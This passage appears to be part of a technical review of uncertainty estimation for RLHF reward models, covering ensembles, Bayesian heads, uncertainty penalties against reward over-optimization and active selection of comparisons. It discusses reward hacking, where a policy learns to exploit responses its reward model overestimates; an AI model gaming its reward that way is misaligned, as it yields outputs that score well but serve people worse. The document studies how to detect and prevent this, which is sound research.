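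The most encouraging result comes from an ensemble of three networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. Its epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.97 with the error from scarce data and only 0.015 with the error from noisy labels. But the experiment used only four dataset sizes and four noise levels, with one run of each, to save compute. An estimate that rises and then falls as noise increases can have a correlation of zero. Correlation also ignores the size of a change, so an epistemic estimate that barely falls as data accumulate can still have a perfect correlation.

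*Not Just How Much, But Where* avoids the problem of size.

This 2026 paper shuffles labels in the same way but divides the percentage rise in the epistemic estimate by the percentage rise in the aleatoric one. A ratio of 0 means no leakage, and the paper treats anything above 0.3 as substantial contamination.

How much the epistemic estimate should change with label noise depends on the score. If 100 people have judged one comparison, the variance of the estimated share, Var[p], is about p(1 − p)/100, which is 0.0025 for an even split and 0.0005 for a 95–5 split. The mutual information is about 1/(2 · 100 · ln 2), or 0.007 bits, in both cases. A test that requires the estimate to stay level as label noise rises therefore suits mutual information better than Var[p], which should be about five times higher for the even split and would wrongly be judged faulty.

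The most worrying finding for reward models is that an ensemble separated the two kinds of uncertainty less well when its members started from the same pretrained network. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 and repeated both experiments. The epistemic estimates were much smaller than in ensembles trained from scratch, and the epistemic and aleatoric estimates each had a correlation above 0.9 with the kind of uncertainty they were not meant to measure. The overall error was 0.55, against 0.33 for a comparable ensemble trained from scratch. Most reward-model ensembles also start from a single pretrained model. Mucsányi and colleagues also used pretrained ImageNet networks, which may account for part of the entanglement they found.

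Even without pretraining, the aleatoric estimate from de Jong and colleagues' ensembles identified images of a class left out of the training data just as well as the epistemic estimate did. They suspect that the network gives unfamiliar images the same internal representation as familiar ones. A frozen embedding can hide uncertainty about Icelandic in the same way. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) also cites a result by Tomov and colleagues, in which existing estimators did little better than chance when the data contained real ambiguity.

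### Comparing estimates with known errors

Detecting corrupted images is only a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, argue that a perfect epistemic estimate need not do well on such a task, and that doing well does not make an estimate correct. They built datasets with real inputs and artificial outcomes, for which they could compute the exact posterior over the functions that might have produced the data. With squared error, the epistemic uncertainty of a prediction is then

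(variance of the exact posterior) + (prediction − posterior mean)²

The second term is the model's bias. Because the formula averages over every function consistent with the data, a prediction that is right by luck still counts as uncertain. Of the 17 methods tested, most followed the variance more closely than the full sum, so they missed the bias. The two that came closest to the full sum both build on Gaussian processes. The tests used regression on numerical tables, but uncertainty estimates for reward models also miss the bias whenever all plausible models share a mistake.

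In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) checked five preference models against a synthetic oracle. They sorted comparisons by disagreement, measured as Var[p], into ten equal groups. Accuracy was 92.0% in the group with the least disagreement and 59.4% in the group with the most. Disagreement had an AUROC of 0.670, meaning that it was higher for a wrong prediction than for a right one about 67% of the time.

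This looks better than Gleave and Irving's oracle test, where disagreement had a rank correlation of at most 0.36 with the error. But Var[p] tends to be larger near 50%, where models also make most of their mistakes. If every margin had the same standard deviation of 0.5, Var[p] would be more than 20 times larger for a prediction of 50% than for one of 95%. Distance from 50% alone might therefore have sorted the comparisons about as well. The test also needed the oracle, because disagreement cannot reveal errors that the models share, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) confirms.

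Human disagreement provides a similar check on the aleatoric part. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) classifies texts such as restaurant reviews. It takes the epistemic estimate from disagreement among several heads and trains a separate head to predict how much annotators disagree. On the reviews, with a small language model, this separate head's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.74 with annotators' uncertainty, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary ensemble. The epistemic estimate correlated with errors at 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the ensemble.

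Training on disagreement clearly helps to predict disagreement. But the two estimates could still rise on the same inputs, because both are computed from the same encoded text. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that the estimates cannot collapse into one because they come from different parameters. The correlations above test consistency, not orthogonality.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) runs a similar check on rewards. Its model outputs a distribution of rewards for a response, and that distribution more often has several peaks when repeated human ratings disagree more.

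### Four methods on the same reward models

*RewardUQ* is the broadest comparison on reward models themselves. It covers an ensemble of 20 small two-layer heads on a frozen language model, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 masks on a DPO-trained model, and a Bayesian linear head. The researchers started from general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. They trained on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000). They tuned each method's settings on UltraFeedback and reported results on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning.

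The worst outcome is a prediction that is confident (the two reward intervals do not overlap) and wrong. With w for the overall accuracy, CT for the share of comparisons that are confident and right, and CF for the share that are confident and wrong, the ranking score is

CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

Suppose a model is right on 80% of comparisons, and is confident and right on 40% of them and confident and wrong on 4%. Its score is 0.48 − 0.11 = 0.37. A model with the same accuracy and zero-width intervals is confident about every comparison, and scores 0.95 − 0.56 = 0.40. So a model that reports no uncertainty can beat one whose confident predictions are right ten times as often as they are wrong. Raising the zero-width model's accuracy to 90% lifts its score to 0.62. The score depends heavily on accuracy, so a high score is not in itself evidence of good uncertainty estimates.

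The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it when both trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Starting from a Skywork model gave higher accuracy and a larger share of confident, correct predictions. When training started from a general-purpose model, as in most earlier studies, the two methods that freeze the language model did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adapt it.

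Larger models brought diminishing returns, because confident mistakes fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose. These results also depend on the width of the intervals. The researchers used two standard deviations on either side for the small heads and dropout, but half a standard deviation for the linear head, so "confident" does not mean the same thing for every method.

Calibration was similar across methods. The average gap between predicted and observed preference rates was generally below 0.10, and the corresponding error for the interval bounds was below 0.04.

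The error for the bounds counts an upper bound only when it is too low and a lower bound only when it is too high, so a method could avoid any error by always giving bounds of 0% and 100%.

None of these measures tests whether the estimates separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, because RewardBench gives a single preferred response for each comparison. Suppose people split 52–48 over the two photosynthesis answers, and a reward model has learned this precisely. It gives rewards of 0.04 and −0.04, with intervals of 0.01 either side. The intervals do not overlap, so the prediction is confident, but 48% of individual labels will contradict it. At an overall accuracy of 80%, a confident mistake lowers the score by more than twice as much as a confident correct prediction raises it. A method that widened its intervals wherever people disagree would therefore score higher, although its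 epistemic estimate would be worse.

### A judge of loaded dice

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tests estimates of both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty against known answers. It uses a language model prompted to act as a judge, not a trained reward model. The judge predicts how a group of people would divide their labels. Lail's method counts this prediction as a certain number of labels, called the trust, and adds the real labels to them. A small regression sets the trust for each item from features such as its closeness to items people have already labelled.

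Suppose the judge predicts an even split on a yes-or-no question, and its prediction counts as much as five labels. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.13 bits are epistemic. After ten real labels that also split evenly, the total is still 1 bit, but the epistemic part falls to 0.05 bits.

In the controlled test, the judge read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice and predicted how 100 rolls of each would fall. Some descriptions gave no information about the die's bias and others described it closely. Between zero and ten actual rolls served as labels. Lail knew each die's true bias, and so both the true spread of its rolls (which plays the part of human disagreement) and the true error of each estimate. The rank correlations were:

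| Estimate | With true disagreement | With true error |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| Epistemic | 0.08 | 0.66 |

Each estimate tracks its own kind of uncertainty and is largely unaffected by the other. As rolls accumulated, the epistemic estimate fell by almost three quarters, while the aleatoric estimate stayed within 5% of the true value. The judge's stated confidence was useless by comparison. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 0.4 when the only information was that the die was weighted, although the judge's error was about the same in both cases.

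However, the regression's features included the type of description, which directly indicated when the judge lacked information. Developers rarely have such a label for real prompts. Total entropy also had a correlation of 0.57 with the error, not far below 0.66, because this judge tended to predict an even split when it lacked information.

Lail's other experiment used ChaosNLI, in which 100 annotators each judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The method started with zero to ten labels for each of 3,113 items and chose a tenth of the items for further labelling. Lail then used held-out labels to measure how much the new labels reduced the distance between the estimated and actual shares of annotators who gave each answer.

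| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic score (mutual information) | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |

The epistemic score removed 83% more error than entropy, which did no better than chance. But choosing the items with the fewest labels worked about as well as the epistemic score (difference 0.7, 95% interval −6.3 to 7.1). Lail's planned main comparison used a related score, the expected benefit of one more label. That score removed 12.7 units of error, and its advantage over entropy was inconclusive.

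The tie occurred because the regression estimated that the judge was about equally trustworthy on every item, with each prediction worth around five labels, so the epistemic score mostly ranked items by how many labels they had. The score could identify Icelandic law as unfamiliar before anyone had labelled a question about it only if trust in the judge varied between items, and ChaosNLI could not be used to test that. Lail knows of no public dataset with both large differences in familiarity and many labels per item.

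### How the methods compare

The evidence in this table comes from different tasks and measures, so the numbers do not rank the methods against one another.

| Method | What its spread responds to | Known blind spot | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble fine-tuned from one pretrained model | Random starting weights and resampled labels, where the data leave room for them | Errors from the shared pretraining or the labels | Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 59.4% as disagreement rose (Formenti and colleagues), but Gleave and Irving found a correlation with error of at most 0.36 |
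| Ensemble with separate pretraining runs | The same, plus differences between pretraining runs | Mistakes that every member makes | Detected about twice as much overestimated reward as members from one pretraining run (Eisenstein and colleagues) |
| Bayesian linear head | How well the training comparisons cover a direction of the embedding | Anything the embedding leaves out or misplaces | Highest score in most settings of *RewardUQ*, which does not test the split |
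| Laplace approximation over LoRA adapters | How tightly the labels constrain the adapter weights | Errors in the frozen weights | Better best-of-n selection with a very small reward model (Yang and colleagues) |
| Dropout | How much a prediction depends on individual units | The number of labels, and directions with small weights | With the entropy split on CIFAR-10, correlations of 0.99 with error from scarce data and 0.27 with error from noisy labels (de Jong and colleagues) |
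| Predicted reward variance | Conflicting labels and the network's own mistakes | Comparisons alone do not fix its scale | Better predictions on four datasets with several annotators per comparison, after adding quality thresholds (Fang and colleagues) |
| Separate head trained on annotator disagreement | Text on which annotators tend to disagree | Kinds of text without repeated annotations | Correlation of 0.74 with annotators' uncertainty on restaurant reviews (Mukherjee and colleagues) |
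| Labels from two people per comparison | How far one person's answer changes the prediction of the next | Inputs unlike those with paired labels | Predicted squared error of 0.054 against an actual 0.052 on images (Johnson and colleagues) |
| Label counts plus trust in a judge | The number of labels and the judge's apparent familiarity | Unfamiliarity that the chosen features miss | Correlations of 0.66 with error and 0.08 with disagreement on dice (Lail) |

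## Penalizing uncertain rewards during training

Reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, so the policy learns to repeat bad responses that the reward model overestimates and to stop producing good ones that it underestimates. Over thousands of updates, the policy drifts towards responses whose rewards are too high. The reward model's errors tend to be largest where it had the least training data.

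Suppose a developer uses best-of-n selection to choose among 1,000 responses whose true rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the 500 familiar responses and 2 on the 500 unfamiliar ones. The top-scoring familiar response has a learned reward of about 3.4 and a true reward of about 2.7. The top-scoring unfamiliar response has a learned reward of about 6.8 but a true reward of only 1.4, because most of its score is error. Without a penalty, the developer picks the unfamiliar response, which is worse. Subtracting one standard deviation of the error does not change the choice (2.9 for the familiar response against 4.8 for the unfamiliar one), but subtracting 2.5 standard deviations does (2.1 against 1.8).

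Even a small deduction from the reward can matter in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), so subtracting δ from a response's reward divides its relative probability by e^(δ/β). At β = 0.1, deducting half a point divides the relative probability by about 150.

### Three rules for an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning the rewards r₁, …, r_K from an ensemble into a single reward:

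- the mean of the members' rewards
- the lowest reward that any member gives
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the members' rewards.

The mean is not a cautious rule, because if one of five members overestimates a response by 10 points, the mean still rises by 2. The worst-member rule has no setting to tune and protects against this as long as at least one member does not overestimate the response. However, it is sensitive to the arbitrary constants in Bradley–Terry rewards. If one member gives two responses rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 12 and 13, the lowest rewards are 2 and 1, so the ranking depends only on the first member. The variance rule uses every member, but the developer has to choose λ.

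### The common form

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression. Let p be the distribution of plausible rewards for a response. For an ensemble, p gives each member's reward a probability of 1/K. Now imagine an opponent who can replace p with another distribution Q to make the expected reward as low as possible, but who must pay β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

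min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

To solve this, define Q*(r) = p(r) · e^(−r/β) / Z, where Z = E[e^(−r/β)] makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting Q* into the definition of the KL divergence gives

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log Z

The first term on the right is zero if Q equals Q* and positive otherwise, so the minimum is

r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

If β is very large, the opponent cannot afford to move away from p, and r̃ is the mean. As β approaches zero, moving costs nothing, the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest reward, and r̃ becomes the worst-member rule. Between these limits, expanding the logarithm gives

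r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance, and κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. For a normal distribution, every term after the second is zero. The variance rule is then exact, with λ = 1/(2β).

Suppose eight of ten members give a response a reward of 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56 (dividing by K). The table compares the exact form with the variance rule.

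| β | Exact form | Variance rule, λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.6 |

At β = 1 the variance rule is too lenient, because it ignores that the dissenting members are far below the rest. At β = 0.25 it is too harsh, and its result is lower than any member's reward. The exact form always gives a value between the lowest reward and the mean. At β = 1, adding the third term of the expansion changes the result from −0.08 to −1.10, which is further from the exact value. For this ensemble, the series converges only if β is above about 1.16.

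Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because higher terms are hard to estimate from a few members. With five members, even the variance has a relative error of about 71%. That is a good reason not to add terms, but the exact form can be computed directly from the members' rewards. This estimate tends to be too high, and at small β it depends heavily on the lowest-scoring member. Both faults seem less serious than the variance rule giving a reward of −11.6 when no member gives one below −2.

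They also use the same β for the opponent's penalty and the policy's KL penalty, though they note that the two can differ. With a shared β, a KL weight of 0.01 would imply λ = 50, which is 100 times the λ = 0.5 that gave Coste and colleagues their best results in best-of-n selection.

### Does uncertainty call for a penalty at all?

A Bayesian argument in the same paper leads to the opposite adjustment, which raises the reward of an uncertain response. If e^(r/β) is the probability that a response is "optimal", averaging it over the plausible rewards gives an adjusted reward of β log E[e^(r/β)]. In the ten-member example with β = 1, this is 1.78, compared with a mean of 1.2.

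The three rules differ in how they average the members' weights. If member i were the only reward model, the best policy would multiply a response's initial probability by the weight e^(r_i/β), up to normalization. The Bayesian version uses the arithmetic mean of these weights, the ensemble-mean rule the geometric mean, and the cautious form the harmonic mean. In the example, the three means are 5.9, 3.3 and 0.63.

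A developer who cares only about expected reward should use the posterior mean, since the training objective is linear in the reward. In the example of 1,000 responses, the correct posterior means would be 2.7 for the familiar response and 1.4 for the unfamiliar one, so the developer would choose correctly without a penalty. A penalty is therefore justified only if the mean of a trained ensemble is not a true posterior mean, because it leaves unreliable scores too far from the average, or if the developer wants to avoid bad outcomes even when doing so lowers expected reward.

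### Tests against a gold reward

Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and they trained five much smaller models on those labels, each with a different random seed. In a second version of the data, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

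In best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, with reward models of 44 million parameters, all three rules beat the average single reward model. The final gold reward was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Over-optimization never appeared with the worst-member or variance rule, but it did appear with the mean when labels were noisy. Averaging alone seems to account for most of the improvement with clean labels, and the penalty matters more when labels are noisy.

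Over-optimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without notably lowering the gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold reward. The cautious rules also helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

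This design offers little evidence about which kind of uncertainty to penalize. The researchers reversed labels at the same rate throughout the data, so no topic was more contested than another, and the gold model gives each response a single true value. Because the experiment contains no answers that people disagree about, it could not detect harm from a penalty that steered the policy away from such answers.

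Zhai and colleagues penalize the standard deviation instead of the variance. With u for the standard deviation of the five LoRA members' rewards and ū for its average over earlier responses, the reward is

mean − β₂(u − ū)

so a response that is more certain than usual gets a small bonus. They argue that the KL penalty is weak where it is most needed. For a single response, β log(π/π_ref) is small or negative if the policy gives the response no more probability than the reference policy does, however bad the response is.

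Zhai and colleagues tested the penalty on Reddit summaries over four random seeds, with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter gold model. Training against the ensemble's mean led to clear over-optimization. Adding the penalty eliminated it and raised the gold reward, although the ensemble's own score was lower. Because the ensemble was the same with and without the penalty, this comparison is better evidence for the penalty itself than a comparison with a single reward model. They warn that the penalty may be too cautious about good responses close to the training data.

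None of these rules helps with errors that every member shares, such as the taste for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

### AdvPO and the worst plausible head

Like the Laplace penalty of Yang and colleagues, last-layer methods can work without an ensemble. Adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), from Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, needs only the embeddings of one trained reward model. The uncertainty of a response with embedding z is

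b · √(zᵀM⁻¹z)

where b sets the size of the confidence region, and M is the sum of zzᵀ over all responses in the training comparisons plus a small multiple of the identity matrix.

Unlike M, the Laplace matrix H uses the difference between the two embeddings in a comparison. If every training comparison pairs two formal answers or two informal ones, the labels contain no information about the value of formality, but the formality direction still counts as well covered under M.

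The other novelty is how AdvPO applies the uncertainty. A standard penalty assumes the worst about each response separately, which may require different head weights for each one. AdvPO looks for a single set of plausible weights that is worst for the policy as a whole. If g is the policy's average embedding minus the average embedding of some reference responses, the policy's guaranteed advantage over those responses is

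θ* · g − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

where θ* is the fitted head. Suppose two responses lie one unit on either side of the reference along an axis whose uncertainty is 1, with b = 1. A separate penalty deducts 1 from each. If the policy produces both equally often, AdvPO deducts nothing, because any weight that makes one response worse makes the other better.

Zhang and colleagues first tested AdvPO with a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model and 7-billion-parameter reward and policy models. Ordinary PPO over-optimized on both datasets, while AdvPO largely avoided over-optimization. They then trained on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labellers compare the resulting responses. On Reddit summaries, AdvPO won 75% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 18%.

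Much of that lead comes from the reference responses. AdvPO beat a version of itself without them by 74% to 17%, but it beat a version of PPO that also used them by only 55% to 39%. The second comparison is a fairer measure of the uncertainty estimate's effect. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the same comparison gave 35.5% to 25%, and the rest were ties. Penalizing each response separately, using the same uncertainty estimate, also beat ordinary PPO, by 50% to 30% on summaries and 33.5% to 27% on dialogues.

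*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a similar penalty but builds the matrix from responses written by the supervised fine-tuned model, before reinforcement learning. The paper interprets the result as epistemic uncertainty. But the matrix doesn't include which responses people have compared, so the penalty measures how unusual a response is for the initial model. Labelling more comparisons could change the penalty only by changing the embedding.

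### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* leaves the reward unchanged and multiplies the KL penalty by the reward's variance:

r − σ² · log(π/π_ref)

The estimated reward then does little to raise or lower the probability of an uncertain response, whereas subtracting a penalty always makes the response less likely. The paper states that the best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/(βσ²)). Under this formula, adding 10 to every reward would change the policy, even though it changes no preference. The correct solution avoids this by subtracting a constant from r for each prompt.

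The researchers trained 80 GPT-2 policies with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO. They used ten reward models to estimate the variance and treated a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. The average true reward was 0.34 with the method and 0.31 without it, which is not a significant difference. But the penalty made training more reliable in this experiment, since only 5% of the policies trained with it did worse than the starting policy, compared with 29% of those trained with ordinary PPO.

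In other runs, with Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model as policies, the variance instead represented how much a diverse population would disagree about a text. A prompted language model estimated this disagreement as a range of scores. Training used a random score from that range, and the middle of the range counted as the truth. With one of the prompted models, the share of Mistral policies that fell below the starting policy dropped from 36% to 7%. This shows that the method can handle noisy scores, but it treats every difference of opinion as measurement error. A developer who could average many people's scores would have much less of that error to guard against.

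Sun and colleagues subtract λ times PURM's overlap score from the mean reward, starting at step 100 of training. With λ = 0, PURM did only slightly better than an ordinary reward model, which suggests that the penalty caused most of the delay in over-optimization. With λ = 100, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

The overlap score is an awkward penalty because it falls when a response's reward stands out from the others. In the earlier example, moving the means 4 points apart reduced the overlap from 1 to 0.14, which at λ = 10 would cut the penalty from 10 to 1.4. If the high mean is an error, the smaller penalty favors that response even more. The delay is still a real result, but it was measured with another reward model trained on the other half of the same preference data, and that model could share some of the first one's mistakes.

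Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. GRPO computes each response's advantage within its group, as described earlier, but also divides by the group's standard deviation. In their example, a wordy answer gets a reward of 20 and raises the group's mean to 9. A good answer with a reward of 8 then has an advantage of −0.15, and the wordy one has +1.66.

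Their reward model predicts a range that should contain the observed rating about 90% of the time. GRPO then multiplies each advantage by

σ²_signal / (σ²_signal + σ²_noise)

where σ²_noise comes from the width of the range, and σ²_signal is the group's variance minus the average noise. A wide range nearly cancels the wordy answer's advantage. But the formula still subtracts the ordinary mean of 9, so the good answer's advantage remains negative.

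On three rating datasets, Pan and colleagues' uncertainty estimates identified the predictions with the smallest errors better than the alternatives did. Their abstract reports less reward hacking, but their experiments include no policy training, and they leave broader tests of reward hacking to future work. *RewardUQ* also trains no policies, in order to evaluate uncertainty estimates without the confounding effects of PPO or DPO. It therefore remains unknown whether its highest-ranked methods would make the best penalties.

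### Which uncertainty to penalize

Suppose a reward model separates the two uncertainties perfectly and scores three answers. The table applies the variance rule with λ = 0.5, first to the epistemic variance alone and then to the sum of both variances.

| Answer | Mean reward | Epistemic standard deviation | Standard deviation between people | Score, epistemic penalty | Score, penalty on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
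| Contested | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.98 | −0.02 |
| Unfamiliar | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Bland | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Of the three answers, the unfamiliar one scores highest without a penalty, the contested one scores highest when only epistemic uncertainty is penalized, and the bland one scores highest when both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are penalized.

The case for penalizing only epistemic uncertainty is that disagreement among people does not make the reward estimate wrong. The model correctly estimates that people value the contested answer at 2 on average, one point more than the bland one. The policy cannot exploit the spread of opinions around that average, because it trains on the estimated mean and not on one reader's opinion. An epistemic penalty also fades once the developer has enough labels, but a penalty on disagreement would permanently push the policy towards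 inoffensive answers that few people like.

The argument for penalizing both kinds of uncertainty is that an answer with a good average reward can still serve some people very badly. Suppose medical advice has a reward of 1 for 95% of readers and −10 for the 5% who have an allergy that the prompt doesn't mention, giving a mean of 0.45. A more careful answer with a reward of 0.4 for everyone has a slightly lower mean, but most developers would surely prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues addressed the same concern by ranking answers by their 1st percentile reward, which helped their reward model avoid harmful answers.

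Variance is a poor way to express this concern because it penalizes unusually high rewards as heavily as unusually low ones. An answer worth −0.1 to 95% of people and 10.9 to the other 5% has the same mean and variance as the medical advice, so the variance rule with λ = 0.5 gives both a score of −2.4. With β = 1, Hahami and colleagues' exact form, applied to the spread between people, gives −7.0 for the advice that harms 5% of readers and −0.05 for the answer that greatly benefits 5%. Scoring each answer by a low percentile of its rewards across people would also distinguish the two.

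Epistemic uncertainty is therefore the better default to penalize. How much to penalize disagreement depends on how much weight the developer wants to give the people an answer serves worst. That penalty should have its own setting, which a developer might raise for medical questions and leave at zero for matters of style. Using one λ for both forces the developer to be as cautious about answers people disagree on as about untested ones.

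Few methods allow separate penalty settings for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The ensemble penalties and AdvPO target epistemic uncertainty. PURM's overlap score rises with both kinds, and so does the width of Pan and colleagues' range, because the range must be wide to contain most observed ratings when raters disagree. The variance in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* is epistemic in the GPT-2 runs and simulated disagreement in the others, so the paper never compares the two on the same task.

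### An ablation in a grid world

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* does compare them, in a very small setting. An agent moves around a 6 × 6 grid with a goal worth 10 points and a trap that gives 4 points but counts against the true objective. The agent has five value estimators, and three simulated annotators rate each move. It picks the action with the highest

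μ / (1 + λ(α · σ_m + β · σ_h))

where σ_m is the disagreement among the estimators, σ_h is the disagreement among the annotators, and α and β are their weights. The table gives the number of visits to the trap.

| Discount for | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Estimator disagreement only | 4 |
| Both | 0 |

Each discount helped, and using both worked best. But the annotators were designed to disagree most at the trap, where one of them had five times as much noise as elsewhere. Disagreement was therefore highest where the reward was wrong. The grid has no square where annotators disagree and the reward is right, so the experiment could show a benefit from penalizing disagreement but not the harm.

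The reported returns also make it unclear how well the agent did its task. With both discounts, its true return was −4.0, which is what an agent would receive for taking 40 steps at −0.1 each and never reaching the goal. Yet its observed return was 9.1, which suggests that it did reach the goal.

None of the language-model experiments penalizes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately on the same reward model. Such a test would need a simulated population whose members disagree, instead of a single gold model, and labels from two people for each comparison so that the reward model could estimate both uncertainties. The developer could then train policies with a penalty on each uncertainty alone, on both and on neither, and compare them at the same KL divergence. The comparison would show how much avoiding contested answers lowers the average reward across the population and how much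 it raises the reward of the worst-served group.

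## Choosing which comparisons to put to people

A developer who collects labels in rounds can use the current reward model to choose the next comparisons, following what researchers call an acquisition rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used a rule based on ensemble disagreement. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the clip with the better behaviour. Three reward models, each trained on its own resampled copy of the data, predicted the choice for ten times as many pairs as people would label. People then labelled the pairs for which the models' predictions varied most.

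The results were mixed, and Christiano and colleagues report that in some tasks the rule "actually impairs performance" compared with choosing pairs at random. They call the variance a crude approximation and say they would ideally have chosen questions by the expected value of the answer. In these tests, a program labelled the clips and always preferred the one with the higher true reward, so the labels contained no human disagreement and the tests could not show whether the rule avoids disputed questions. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a master's thesis that set out to explain such mixed results, found that the benefit over random choice depends strongly on the environment and the task.

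### How total uncertainty gets stuck

Suppose a developer has two topics, and an unknown share of people prefer the first response on each. On the length of explanations, 100 people have answered and split evenly. On Icelandic law, nobody has answered, and the model assigns equal probability to every share from 0 to 1. The model predicts 50% for both topics, so each has a total uncertainty of 1 bit.

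The first new label goes to Icelandic law and moves that prediction to 67% (or 33%). Its total uncertainty falls to 0.92 bits, while the length question stays at 1 bit. A rule that ranks by total uncertainty now switches to the length question and uses the rest of the label budget on it, because more evenly split answers keep that prediction near 50%. The rule would return to Icelandic law only if the length prediction drifted as far as 67%, which is practically impossible if people really are divided.

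The BALD score is 0.007 bits for length and 0.28 bits for Icelandic law. The Icelandic law score falls to 0.20 bits after one label and to roughly 0.7/n bits after n labels, whichever way people answer. The BALD rule therefore keeps selecting comparisons about Icelandic law until that topic also has about 100 labels. It passes over the disputed question of length because the 100 existing answers already give a good estimate of the share of people on each side.

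### Near-duplicates in a batch

Choosing one comparison at a time is impractical with language models, because the developer would have to retrain after every answer. Developers send out comparisons in batches instead, but those with the highest BALD scores are often nearly identical.

Suppose two equally plausible models predict 90% and 10% for a comparison, which gives it a BALD score of 0.53 bits. The scores of 320 copies add up to 170 bits, but there is only 1 bit to learn, which is whether the first or second model is right. The first label provides 0.53 bits and the second only 0.21. Scoring the whole batch correctly would mean accounting for 2³²⁰ possible sets of answers, and even the usual approximations take too much compute.

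Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, met this problem in the Reddit summaries that Gleave and Irving had used without success. The 92,858 comparisons share about 14,000 prompts. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical BALD batch were distinct, and some prompts appeared more than ten times. Their method, BAL-PM, works as follows:

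1. The developer runs every prompt and response through a frozen language model once and stores the embeddings.
2. An ensemble of small multi-layer heads trains on the labels collected so far and gives each unlabelled comparison a BALD score U.
3. For each prompt x, the developer finds the 13th-nearest prompt in the embedding space and counts how many prompts within that distance are already in the training set or the batch. Call this count n.
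4. The rule adds the comparison with the highest value of the formula below to the batch, updates the counts, and repeats until the batch holds 320 comparisons.
5. People label the batch, and the heads train again from scratch.

U + β · [log D − ψ(n + 1)/d]

D is twice the distance to the 13th neighbour, so log D gives higher scores to prompts in sparsely populated regions. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm, and Melo and colleagues set d to 1. The first neighbour to enter the training set or batch lowers a prompt's score by β, the second by β/2 and the third by β/3. With β = 0.01 these deductions are small, but they kept nearly every batch free of repeated prompts. The bracket comes from an estimate of the entropy of the chosen prompts, so maximizing it spreads the prompts out without using preference labels.

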